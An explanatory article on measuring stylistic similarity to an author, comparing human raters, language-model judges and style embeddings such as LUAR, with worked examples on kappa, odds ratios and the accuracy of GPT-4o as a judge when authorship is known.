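# Language models and human raters as judges of stylistic similarity

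## What it means to score stylistic similarity

Stylistic similarity is how closely a text's manner of writing, apart from its content, resembles a particular author's. Literary scholars and forensic linguists have long had reason to assess it, since forgers imitate authors and some criminals imitate their victims' messages. Measuring it became routine once language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to draft emails, essays and fiction in a given person's style. Anyone who builds such a system needs a way to judge how close its imitations are. The two usual judges are human raters, who score or compare texts, and model judges, which are language models prompted to do the same. A third method uses style embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, and measures how close two lists are.

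An invented case shows the task. One person wrote these three emails:

- "Running late, sorry!! Start without me, I'll read the notes after."
- "Budget looks fine. One thing: who's paying for the van?"
- "Can't do Thursday. Friday? Mornings are better."

Two systems then imitate this person's reply to a meeting invitation. System A produces "Monday works. Is there parking? Walked miles last time." System B produces "Dear all, I am so sorry for the slow reply!! Monday would suit me perfectly, and I will read the notes beforehand. One thing: could you kindly confirm who is paying for the parking?"

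The genuine emails are the *reference texts* and each imitation is a *candidate*. System B's reply has the doubled exclamation mark and several phrases copied from the emails. System A's reply has none of these, but it has the clipped sentences, the missing "I" and the abrupt question. Raters asked which candidate sounds more like the writer could reasonably disagree, because the question doesn't specify what kind of similarity counts.

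### Style, content, genre and quality

*Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) adopts the plainest definition of style, which is how a person says something rather than what they say. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) distinguishes writing style from authorial style. *Writing style* is the set of choices of form visible in one text: its words, constructions and punctuation, and their proportions. *Authorial style* is the set of choices a writer makes repeatedly across texts, and similarity to an author concerns those repeated choices. Some researchers also use "style" for a property such as formality, politeness or sentiment. Wang points out that a tool's success at telling formal from informal sentences is not evidence that it can recognise an author.

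Situation and convention also shape a text. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) follows corpus linguists in using *style* for one person's language habits and *register* for variation with the situation. *Genre* is the conventional form of a text, such as the novel or the product review. The three emails above are short partly because emails between colleagues tend to be short, so a judge who rewards brevity may be rewarding a candidate for sounding like an email.

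According to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), scholars do not agree on how genre, register and style differ. Wang also recounts an argument by the linguist Jack Grieve that authors in the same situation, such as two columnists on the same newspaper, choose slightly different registers, and that statistical comparisons of style pick up those choices. Whichever view is right, a comparison is easier to interpret when the reference texts and both candidates belong to one genre.

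Most authors write in more than one style. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) modelled 40,000 authors from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia, grouping each author's texts into up to seven clusters of similar style. One cluster best described 21% of authors, while 61% needed two to four and 18% needed five or more. A similarity score therefore depends partly on which reference texts are chosen. If the references are three emails to colleagues, a candidate text that matches how the author writes to a sister could be true to the author's style and still score badly.

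Stylistic similarity is separate from writing quality, since a faithful imitation of a clumsy writer has to be clumsy too. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had human writers and language models imitate 50 award-winning authors, then asked readers which excerpt in each pair better captured the author's style and which was better written. When the models worked from instructions and samples alone, general readers showed no significant preference on style (odds ratio 1.06 for choosing the AI excerpt over the human one) but favoured the AI excerpt on quality (odds ratio 1.82). A judge asked only "which is better?" will mix the two judgements.

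### What a similarity score can stand for

Researchers use similarity scores as evidence for three different claims about a text: that the author could have written it (*authorship plausibility*), that readers recognize the author in it (*perceived resemblance*), and that the author would accept it as their own (*author acceptance*). A different authority decides each claim, so a text can satisfy one but not another.

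In a *known-authorship test*, one candidate text really is by the target author, so the judge's choice is either right or wrong. Imitations can't be scored this way because the target author did not write them. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, therefore ask whether a text *could* belong to the same individual, using two tasks from forensic linguistics. Authorship attribution means picking the most likely author from a list, and authorship verification means deciding whether two texts share an author.

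Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used the same idea to set a threshold for successful imitation. The average distance between the style embeddings of two Amazon reviews was 0.197 when one person wrote both and 0.371 when different people wrote them. A cut-off of about 0.265 best separated the two groups, and an imitation succeeded if its distance from the author's text was smaller than that. Gemini 3 Pro did best of six language models, but it also copied sentences and phrases from the author's reviews far more than human authors repeat themselves, much as system B did with the emails. An imitation can therefore pass this test because it reuses the author's words.

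Perceived resemblance depends on readers' judgments, and different readers can judge the same texts differently. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations on style (odds ratio 0.16), while general readers had no preference (odds ratio 1.06). Neither group was wrong about its own perception. A score for perceived resemblance therefore describes a particular audience and means little unless the researcher says who that audience was.

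Under author acceptance, the writer decides whether a text matches their style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing an AI draft until it sounded like them. Participants rated the edited drafts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone. By embedding similarity, though, the edited drafts remained much closer to AI text than to the participants' own writing. The ratings and embedding scores were only weakly correlated (0.244).

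The participants may have missed traces of the AI draft, or noticed them and not cared. The measurement was also limited because it relied on two unaided texts per person, from different writing tasks. But if the goal is a letter the sender is content to sign, the sender's view is the relevant one, even when it differs from the embedding score. Most evaluations don't collect the sender's view. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) concede in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* that their own test, in which a third party chooses between two candidates, does not fully capture the author's first-person perspective.

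### Raters, model judges and the two formats

That test is a *pairwise comparison*, the standard format, in which the judge sees a reference text and two candidates and chooses the closer candidate. The share of comparisons that a system wins is its *win rate*. The alternative is a *pointwise rating*, in which the judge sees one candidate and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 5. Jangra and colleagues chose comparisons because psychologists have found them more reliable than absolute ratings, which require each rater to decide individually what a 3 means. But a comparison only ranks the candidates, so a system can win 90% of its pairs against a very weak rival and still sound nothing like the author.

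Chakrabarty and colleagues used a procedure typical of careful work with human raters. Each reader saw a passage by the original author and two imitations, in random order and without knowing who or what had produced them. The reader chose the imitation that better captured the author's style and voice, then justified the choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text. Expert readers received $100 for every ten comparisons, which helps explain the appeal of automatic judges.

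A model judge works from nearly the same materials as a human rater. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, gave the language model GPT-4o five texts by an author, two candidate texts, and a list of style elements. The model had to write an explanation before choosing. Cho and colleagues report that the additional examples, the list and the explanation each helped make the verdicts more accurate than in an earlier design, though accuracy varied considerably between authors.

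Model judges can also give pointwise scores. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, Sawant (2026) had a model read an author's samples and write five yes-or-no questions about traits of the author's style. A candidate text's score was the share of those traits that the model then found in it.

### How style embeddings work

A style embedding converts a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. To compare two texts, a researcher computes the *cosine similarity* of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The similarity can be used as a pointwise score, and picking the candidate with the higher score gives a pairwise choice.

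The most common embedding in this literature is LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, introduced. It converts a collection of texts by one author into 512 numbers. Nobody tells the network which features make up a style. In training it receives batches of 256 collections, two by each of 128 authors, and for each collection *i* and its partner *j* by the same author the training procedure raises the quantity

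log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ / τ) ]

Here z is a collection's vector scaled to length 1, so zᵢ·zⱼ is the cosine similarity. The sum runs over every other collection in the batch, and τ is a constant, 0.01, that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction grows as the partner moves closer to *i* relative to the 254 collections by other people. After enough batches, texts by the same author lie near each other, even if that author was not in the training data. How well this works on new kinds of writing depends on the training data; a version trained on Reddit comments transferred better than versions trained on Amazon reviews or fan fiction.

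The individual numbers in such a vector have no meaning of their own. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* that a vector is informative only in relation to other vectors. They also tested whether LUAR's method depends on topic by hiding all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs during training. This removed nearly half of the text, yet the embeddings were usually only slightly worse at finding texts by the same author. This is good evidence that the method can draw on style, but the researchers doubt that anyone can separate style from content completely.

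The difficulty is that authors have favourite subjects. If one person posts only about cycling, a network can recognise that person by the word "derailleur". Wegmann and colleagues attacked the problem through the choice of training examples. They trained on triples of Reddit posts: an anchor, a second post by the same author, and a post by someone else from the same conversation as the anchor. Because the other author's post usually shares the anchor's topic, topic no longer gives away the answer. Training reduces the loss

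max(0, d(anchor, same) − d(anchor, different) + margin)

where d is the distance between two vectors. The loss reaches zero once the post by the same author is closer to the anchor than the other post by at least the margin.

Conversations are an imperfect control for topic, since two posts in one thread may discuss different things and an author may return to one topic in many threads. To train the embedding in *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4 write pairs of near-paraphrases that differ in one of 40 style features. A training triple might match an anchor sentence in the active voice with another active sentence on an unrelated subject, and contrast it with a passive paraphrase of the anchor. They trained the final version on an equal mix of these artificial triples and the Reddit triples of Wegmann and colleagues.

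Content still affects the similarity scores that style embeddings produce. Patel and colleagues compared an anchor sentence with one that matched its style and another that matched its content. The style match scored higher in 29% of cases with StyleDistance, 22% with the embedding of Wegmann and colleagues, and 3% with LUAR. Yet when Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six embeddings, not including StyleDistance, recognised pairs of reviews by the same author, a version of LUAR came first and the embedding of Wegmann and colleagues came last. Each author's reviews covered different product categories, so a shared product cannot explain LUAR's lead. An embedding that is less affected by content is therefore not necessarily better at recognising authors, and researchers choosing an embedding have to decide which matters more for their purpose.

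A cosine similarity is also hard to interpret without reference points. On blog posts, Sawant found an average LUAR similarity of 0.756 for posts by the same blogger and 0.626 for posts by different bloggers. AI imitations of 50 bloggers averaged between 0.484 and 0.508 depending on the method, so they were less similar to their targets than posts by different bloggers were to each other. Sawant also scored the same 1,000 imitations with the five-question model judge and with a count of common function words such as "the" and "of". No two of the three measures had a correlation above 0.07. The model judge scored one of the four imitation methods clearly higher than the others, while LUAR showed almost no difference between them. This was one study with an unusual judging protocol, but it suggests that these measures are not interchangeable.

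### Percent agreement and kappa

When two judges score the same pairs, the simplest comparison is *percent agreement*, the share of pairs on which they make the same choice. Its weakness is that judges agree some of the time by luck. *Kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two judges agree completely, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge picks each option. If two raters pick system A with frequencies p and q, they will agree by chance on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the pairs.

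Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs. The table shows two ways in which this could happen.

| | Each rater picks A 50 times | Each rater picks A 80 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 35 | 65 |
| Both pick B | 35 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50 | 68 |
| Kappa | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06 |

In the right-hand column, each rater chose system B 20 times, but they both chose it on only five pairs. Two people choosing at random at the same rates would both choose B on four pairs on average. Nearly all of the raters' agreement comes from a shared habit of picking A, so the 70% is almost no evidence that they can distinguish pairs where A is closer from pairs where B is closer. The low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless, because A may really be closer in most pairs.

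For larger groups, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which applies the same correction to the average agreement between all pairs of raters. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 for expert readers on style and 0.10 for general readers, in the comparisons where the AI worked from a prompt alone. Jangra and colleagues report an agreement ratio of 0.641 for style in a small human study. This ratio includes agreement by chance, so it is not directly comparable with kappa. With two options, each chosen half the time, it would correspond to a kappa of 0.28.

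How much raters agree limits how closely any model judge can match them, but raters who agree can still be wrong. Two people who both judge style by exclamation marks would choose system B's email every time.

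## How human raters judge style, and how much they agree

A known-authorship test can show whether people recognise an author's style. Gabora, O'Connor and Ranjan (2012), in *The Recognizability of Individual Creative Styles Within and Across Domains*, gave 29 creative writing students such a test. As a refresher, the students read three well-known passages by each of ten famous writers. They then read 20 obscure passages, two per writer, and guessed who wrote each. The researchers avoided passages with telltale names and discarded any guess where the student might have seen the passage before.

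The students named the right author 37% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A student who answers "Hemingway" every time will get all the Hemingway passages right, so Gabora and colleagues also calculated a hit rate that penalises overuse of a name. It multiplies the share of an author's passages that the student identified by the share of the student's answers naming that author that were correct. On this measure the students scored 29%, against 7% for guessing. In groups of six to eight, they also tried to identify unseen pieces by classmates whose work they knew, and were right 41% of the time, against 17% for guessing.

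Trained readers can therefore recognise some of an author's style from a short passage, though these students were wrong more often than right. They could also use clues other than style. The ten famous writers ranged from Jane Austen to Douglas Coupland, so a student who could only guess the century would do better than chance, and classmates tend to know each other's favourite subjects.

### Readers' choices between imitations

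In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers judged imitations instead. Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the 50 authors to be imitated, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the team prepared 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a summary of what happens in another passage, the original. Twenty-eight writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes used these materials to write their own versions of the passages in the authors' styles, in up to 450 words each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI imitation.

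For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete books, excluding the original passage. Each fine-tuned model produced one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations of that author, adding 90 pairs. They replaced outputs that copied the author's wording or left out content, and had GPT-4o correct slips in grammar and logic.

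The same 28 writers served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair blind, choosing the imitation closer to the original in voice and style.

| Readers and type of AI text | AI win rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Fleiss' kappa |
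|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted AI | 29% | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.29) | 0.58 |
| General readers, prompted AI | 51% | 1.06 (0.90 to 1.25) | 0.10 |
| Experts, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 8.16 (4.69 to 14.20) | 0.54 |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 80% | 16.65 (13.03 to 21.28) | 0.26 |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the win rates, and the reason is technical. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The researchers entered every comparison in their statistical model twice, once for each excerpt, so their ratio divides the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's odds of winning. If the AI wins a share *p* of comparisons, the result is

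odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

With *p* at 0.74, p / (1 − p) is about 2.9 and its square is about 8. Experts therefore chose the fine-tuned AI almost three times as often as the human imitation, not eight times as often. Likewise, the ratio of 0.16 means they chose the human imitation about two and a half times as often as the prompted AI.

The even split among general readers for prompted AI is an average over three models. General readers chose Gemini's imitations 46% of the time, GPT-4o's 53% and Claude's 54%. Experts ranked the models in the same order, choosing their imitations 17%, 32% and 38% of the time. Each model was compared with different human imitations, which may partly explain the order, but general readers were evidently responding to some of the same differences as the experts.

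After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, general readers by a wider margin (p = 0.021 for the difference between the groups). Raters preferred the fine-tuned imitations of Roxane Gay in 99% of comparisons but those of Tony Tulathimutte in 18%, and the median across the 30 authors was 83%. General readers made seven-eighths of the judgements behind these figures.

One human imitation of Junot Díaz shows how much a win depends on the rival. All three experts preferred it to a Gemini imitation, praising its chatty, colloquial voice and objecting to Gemini's overwrought metaphors. But all three preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o's imitation to the same human text, which one of them found restrained and formal beside the AI's fragments, parentheses and Spanish slang. The prompted models date from 2024, so their win rates are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

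The experiment also cannot show whether the experts were right. Including a genuine passage among the candidates would have provided a check, but the researchers left out the original because readers might remember it or find it online.

### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined readers' written reasons in a smaller version of the experiment, with the same 28 experts and 131 general readers. They counted majority verdicts instead of individual judgements, which exaggerates any preference. For example, a majority of experts preferred the fine-tuned AI on style in 81% of pairs, while 74% of the experts' individual choices favoured it.

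General readers mostly rewarded clear text that flowed well and was easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or powerful without saying what made it so. Experts wrote longer justifications, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed syntax, pacing, imagery and the narrator's point of view, and they marked down voices that seemed affected.

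Experts and general readers sometimes reacted to the same feature in opposite ways. In one comparison of writing quality, an expert admired the idiosyncratic, heavily internet-influenced voice of an imitation of Tulathimutte, while a general reader found its conversational manner hard to follow. Another general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". That is a reasonable complaint about quality, but a reader who applied it to style would be penalising the imitation for matching Wallace, who was known for very long sentences.

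Chakrabarty and Dhillon mainly asked what readers consider good writing, and their contrast rests largely on quoted examples. Their work is still relevant to style because readers did not fully separate style from quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that general readers' judgements of the two had a correlation of 0.52 for prompted AI and 0.45 after fine-tuning. For experts, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.39. The researchers suggest that the clichés and over-explanation of prompted AI lowered experts' opinion of both its style and its quality, and that experts could judge style separately once fine-tuning had removed these faults.

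The experts' agreement evidently did not depend on a shared dislike of obvious signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned imitations, yet the experts' kappa for style was 0.54 on these, close to the 0.58 on prompted AI. Experts were less likely to choose excerpts with high Pangram scores, but Pangram scored most human excerpts at 0 and most prompted AI excerpts at 1, so this result nearly repeats the finding that experts preferred the human excerpts.

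The experts also tended to cite the same evidence for their judgments. Two of them independently named over-explaining as the main flaw in an imitation of Annie Ernaux. However, in interviews after the experiment, one writer admitted to having been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over more distinctive work.

### What a low kappa can mean

A kappa of 0.10 means that two general readers chose the same prompted imitation only about 55% of the time. They may have been careless, had different tastes, or understood the question differently. It is less likely that the two imitations were too evenly matched to choose between, since experts agreed fairly well about the same pairs.

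To guard against carelessness, the researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons, and flagged those whose reasons were generic, off-topic or at odds with their choice. Three passages of 450 words would take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, so a rater could skim heavily and still meet the 30-second minimum. Writing a plausible reason takes some attention, but a rater could do it after glancing at a few sentences.

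Even so, a rough calculation shows that carelessness cannot explain the whole pattern. A little over half of general readers would have to click at random to lower kappa from 0.58 to 0.10, if the rest chose exactly as the experts did. Those random choices would also pull the win rates towards 50%, so prompted AI would win about 41% of comparisons and fine-tuned AI about 61%. The actual figures were 51% and 80%. General readers favoured the fine-tuned AI even more strongly than experts did, which random clicking could not produce.

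Kappa also depends on the texts. The general readers' kappa rose to 0.26 for the fine-tuned imitations, although the researchers recruited and checked readers in the same way. The results for Gay and Tulathimutte suggest that some of these pairs had a winner that was obvious to almost everyone.

The raters' written reasons suggest that they used different criteria. A reader who values clarity and one who values a distinctive voice will often choose differently, even if both are careful. But the reasons don't show whether the raters had different tastes or different ideas of what "closer in voice and style" meant. A rater might notice Wallace's long sentences and dislike them, or might never have thought of sentence length as part of style.

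Some additions to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

- **Repeat some pairs.** If the same reader sees a pair again later, with the excerpts swapped, a careless reader will often change their answer. A reader with settled tastes will usually repeat it. Close calls also produce changed answers, so the repeated pairs should include some that most readers find easy.
- **Include pairs with a known answer.** One candidate could be an unfamiliar passage by the target author and the other a passage by a very different writer. An attentive reader should get most of these right whatever their taste.
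- **Narrow the question.** Half of the readers could answer the general question while the other half judge only sentence rhythm, or only vocabulary. If agreement rises with the narrower question, the general wording was part of the problem. A narrower question also measures less of what people mean by style, so higher agreement would come at a price.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make a group's verdict useless. If readers' errors are independent, a standard formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of the average of *n* readers:

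reliability = nκ / [1 + (n − 1)κ]

For prompted AI, 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.10 reach a reliability of 0.68, and three experts with a kappa of 0.58 reach 0.81. Reliability here means that a new group of the same kind would give similar verdicts. It would take 12 or 13 general readers to match the reliability of a single expert. Adding general readers gives a more stable estimate of what general readers think, but it won't bring their verdict closer to the experts'.

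In a small study by Jangra and colleagues, crowdsourced participants agreed more about content (an agreement ratio of 0.779) than about style (0.641), and least about copy-editing (0.400), where they judged how useful a text was. This order is plausible because people can check content against something fixed, while usefulness depends on what each person would do with the text. Two raters choosing at random between two options would agree about half the time, so a ratio of 0.400 suggests that the raters had more than two options, that agreement required more than two people, or that raters tended to make opposite choices. The ratio for style therefore supports little beyond a comparison with content within this study.

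### Text length, number of samples and fatigue

Short texts give a reader less to judge. Suppose an author uses a semicolon about once every 200 words, at random points. A passage of 44 words, the length of one Hemingway passage in the test by Gabora and colleagues, would contain no semicolon about 80% of the time. A passage of 450 words would lack one only about 11% of the time. Many habits of style are similarly infrequent, so a short passage may give the reader no chance to notice them.

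Gabora and colleagues suspected that their writing students did worse because the passages were short. In a parallel test, art students identified which famous artist had made a painting they hadn't seen before 76% of the time. The researchers suggest that a painting carries more information about its maker than a short passage does. This is weak evidence about length, since the art students also chose among only five artists instead of ten. Jangra and colleagues likewise attribute the poor results of their best combination of automatic measures on Reddit posts to short texts, but what limits software may not limit people.

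Readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues saw only the original passage, whereas the writers who produced the imitations had studied 20 excerpts by each author. All three texts on the screen described the same events, so a difference in subject was less likely to sway the readers' choice. But a reader can't tell from one passage which features are the author's habits and which belong to that scene. If an imitation used a habit found throughout the author's other books but not in this passage, a reader new to the author could easily count it as a mistake. Strictly, the scores measure resemblance to one passage. Every style comparison used a single reference text, so the experiment can't show how much more samples would change the verdicts.

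Style comparisons are also tiring. Each comparison has three passages of up to 450 words, so a batch of ten could require reading 13,500 words. That could take close to an hour, before the rater writes any reasons. The researchers paid experts a third more for such a batch than for one on writing quality, because it took more mental effort. Jangra and colleagues advised their raters to take breaks.

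General readers agreed less than experts even though they made fewer style judgements in the experiment, about nine each on average compared with about 26, so the number of comparisons does not explain the gap. Pay is a more serious complication, because experts earned $10 per style comparison and general readers about $15 an hour. The experts therefore had both more training and a stronger incentive to read closely. Offering some general readers the experts' rate would show how much of the gap is due to money. To detect fatigue, researchers could give each rater the pairs in a different random order and check whether agreement declines towards the end of a session.

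### The author as rater

Authors who judge their own style have read far more of their work than a rater who sees a single sample. In the study by Baumler and colleagues described earlier, participants found their edited AI drafts true to their style, while an embedding placed the drafts nearer to AI text.

Each participant first listed some details to include, such as where a couple had met. In the editing tasks, the language model o4-mini turned these details into a draft, which the participant then revised for at least two minutes. Participants then rated how well the texts captured their style on five-point scales. The researchers measured similarity with LUAR, the embedding that best identified participants from the texts they had written alone. They expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, a *g* of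 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Participants rated the edited text as more like them than the original draft (g = 0.56), and its similarity to their unaided writing, as measured by LUAR, rose by almost the same amount (g = 0.55). The edits also brought the text closer to the participant's own writing than to other people's.

Participants' ratings and LUAR embedding scores differed on how far the editing had gone. In the ratings, the difference between edited and unaided texts was practically zero (g = 0.01, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.19). By LUAR similarity, the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the participant's own unaided writing (g = 1.43). They were also closer to other participants' edited drafts than to the participant's own unaided writing (g = 1.14). The ratings and embedding scores were weakly correlated (0.244), so each accounts for only about 6% of the variation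 in the other.

Part of this conflict comes from comparing answers to different questions. Participants said how well a text represented them, while the embedding analysis tested whether the text was closer to AI writing or to their own. A text can be closer to AI writing and still represent its author well enough to satisfy them. A test closer to the participants' question would check whether an edited draft is as similar to its author's unaided writing as two of that author's unaided texts are to each other.

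The participants' ratings may be unreliable as a measure of style. Participants knew which texts they had written and which they had edited, and people may feel that a text is theirs because they have worked on it. The researchers suggest that some participants may have looked for well-known signs of AI, such as the word "delve" or em dashes, and missed broader patterns. Participants may also have judged that a text sounded like them partly because its content was true of them. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited documents, and one edit changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Such corrections can make a text feel more personal without changing its style.

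The researchers acknowledge that the embedding scores may understate the similarity because of the mismatch in writing tasks noted earlier. An embedding can also respond to patterns that the writer doesn't care about. Participants cared about details as small as changing "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help". Some switched to British spelling, cut flowery language, or added religious phrases to a letter of condolence, and others added clichés.

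The right measure depends on how the text will be used. The sender's own judgment can settle whether a letter is fit to send, but it is poor evidence for the claim that edited drafts are indistinguishable from unaided writing. The embedding result and the finding that different people's edited drafts resembled each other both count against that claim. To learn whether a spouse or friend would notice the use of AI, researchers should ask readers who know the writer. Baumler and colleagues did not ask such readers, and they point out that these readers might catch traces of AI that the writer had missed.

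## How a model judge scores style, and how accurate it is when the author is known

Researchers can test a model judge on texts whose authors are known before relying on it to compare imitations. Cho and colleagues and Jangra and colleagues both published such tests. Their best judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The exact accuracies apply only to those models, but the tests also show what makes the task easy or hard.

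### One comparison, step by step

Cho and colleagues needed a judge to evaluate TICL, their technique for getting a language model to write like a particular person from fewer than ten samples. They took their authors from two collections: CMCC, which holds emails and essays by students on controversial topics, and CCAT, which holds news articles by journalists. GPT-4o made each comparison in a single call:

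1. The prompt begins with five reference texts by the author.
2. Two candidates follow, labelled A and B.
3. The prompt asks which candidate the author is more likely to have written, going by similarity of style. It lists eight elements to consider (length, format, paragraph structure, sentence structure, punctuation, syntax, voice and diction) and tells the model to ignore content.
4. A further rule tells the model to mark down a candidate that contains incoherent text or odd formatting, such as random dashes, if the other candidate and the author's samples do not.
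5. The model writes a short explanation under each of these headings, and then answers "A" or "B".

The explanation comes first so that the model, which writes its output in order, can draw on it when choosing the final letter. The explanation may still not give the real reason for the choice.

The list of elements also counts length and format as style, so in the email example at the start, system A's reply would earn credit for being short. The rule about odd text means that the judge is partly scoring quality. The rule was probably included because a rival system in the experiment used a small model that was prone to repetition and stray template text.

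Other researchers divide the work between calls. Sawant used one call to check a candidate for the author's five traits and a separate call to ask whether the same person could have written the candidate and a genuine text. *PersonalBench* (2026) justifies such a split by reporting that when one call handled both tasks, the overall question changed the answers about the traits. Cho and colleagues used only the final letter as their result, so they had less need for independent explanations. Anyone who wants to report *why* a model judge preferred a text should be more careful with a single combined prompt.

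### Why the wrong answer must share the topic

In these tests the wrong candidate, or *distractor*, is a genuine text by someone else, and guessing would be right half of the time.

A model judge, like a style embedding, can identify an author by topic rather than style. If a journalist's reference texts and one candidate are about oil in Chad, and the distractor is about British banks, the judge can choose correctly from the place names alone. Recognizing the topic would not help it compare imitations, because two systems answering the same request will usually write about the same thing.

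For the students, Cho and colleagues could use a distractor that another student had written for the same prompt. The journalists had no prompts in common, so the researchers searched the other journalists' articles for the one most similar to any of the reference texts. They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection.

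This control lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on news from 90.1% to 80.5%, but the first figure covers 20 journalists and the second covers 40. For the 20 journalists in both tests, average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.1%, so the error rate about doubled. Accuracy fell from 96% to 68% for one of them and from 100% to 98% for another. The judge had evidently been relying on subject matter for some authors, despite the instruction to ignore it.

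Other clues may have remained despite the controls. An article with similar vocabulary isn't necessarily about the same events. One student essay that Cho and colleagues reprint ends with the writer's ID number. If the judge saw such sign-offs in both the reference texts and the candidate, they would reveal the answer.

### Reference texts, explanations and ratings

Cho and colleagues also compared several versions of the judge with other methods, using the topic-matched distractors:

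| Method | Reference texts | Student writing | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choice without explanation | 1 | 76.1% | – |
| GPT-4o, choice with explanation | 1 | 78.1% | – |
| GPT-4o, choice with explanation | 3 | 82.6% | – |
| GPT-4o, choice with explanation | 5 | 89.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, choice with explanation | 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Embedding of Wegmann and colleagues | 1 | 71.5% | 61.3% |
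| Embedding of Wegmann and colleagues | 5 | 78.5% | 63.6% |
| Human raters | 5 | 85.4% | – |

Most of the improvement from 76.1% to 89.5% came from the extra reference texts. Adding an explanation gained 2 percentage points when the judge had one reference text, and going from one reference text to five gained another 11. The researchers did not try five texts without an explanation, so the explanation may add more or less than 2 points when the judge has five.

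Sawant found that extra samples also helped the embedding LUAR on blog posts. The study measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair by one author gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair by two authors. AUC was 0.76 with a single post on each side of the comparison and 0.96 with five posts combined on each side. The 0.96 doesn't predict how well LUAR would judge a single email, because the text being judged also combined five posts.

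Model size mattered too. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, did worse than the embedding on student writing and only slightly better on news.

Accuracy looks very poor when GPT-4o rates each candidate separately, and the 20.0% for news is far below what guessing would achieve. A comparison counted as correct only if the author's own text received the higher score. Cho and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to ties, since the two texts very often got the same score.

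Breaking ties at random would raise accuracy to at most 77.5% for student writing and 60% for news, even if every failure had been a tie. The same model did much better by choosing between the candidates, reaching 89.5% and 80.5%. A 5-point scale is too coarse to capture many differences that a direct comparison can detect.

Three people without special training also took the test, on 100 pairs of student texts. They scored 85.4% and GPT-4o scored 89.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't give them the news articles because texts that long could overwhelm them. The result supports using GPT-4o in place of untrained raters for this sort of writing, mostly because it is cheaper and doesn't tire. It doesn't show how GPT-4o compares with expert readers.

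### Keeping only the authors whom the judge recognised

Accuracy ranged from 64% to 100% across the student authors and from 58% to 100% across the journalists. Cho and colleagues suspected that the authors who were harder to identify had a less consistent style. For the main experiment, they kept only the ten authors in each collection whom GPT-4o identified most reliably. On these authors, the judge was right 96.6% of the time for student writing and 96.8% for news.

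Selecting the authors the judge recognises best is reasonable, because if a judge can't recognise an author's genuine writing, its verdicts on imitations of that author are mostly noise. But the figure of about 97% then describes only the easiest authors. GPT-4o averaged 81.6% on the nine students left out and 75.0% on the thirty journalists left out, so on average it was wrong about one time in four for those journalists. The 97% probably overstates the judge's accuracy even for the selected authors, because some will have reached the top ten partly through luck.

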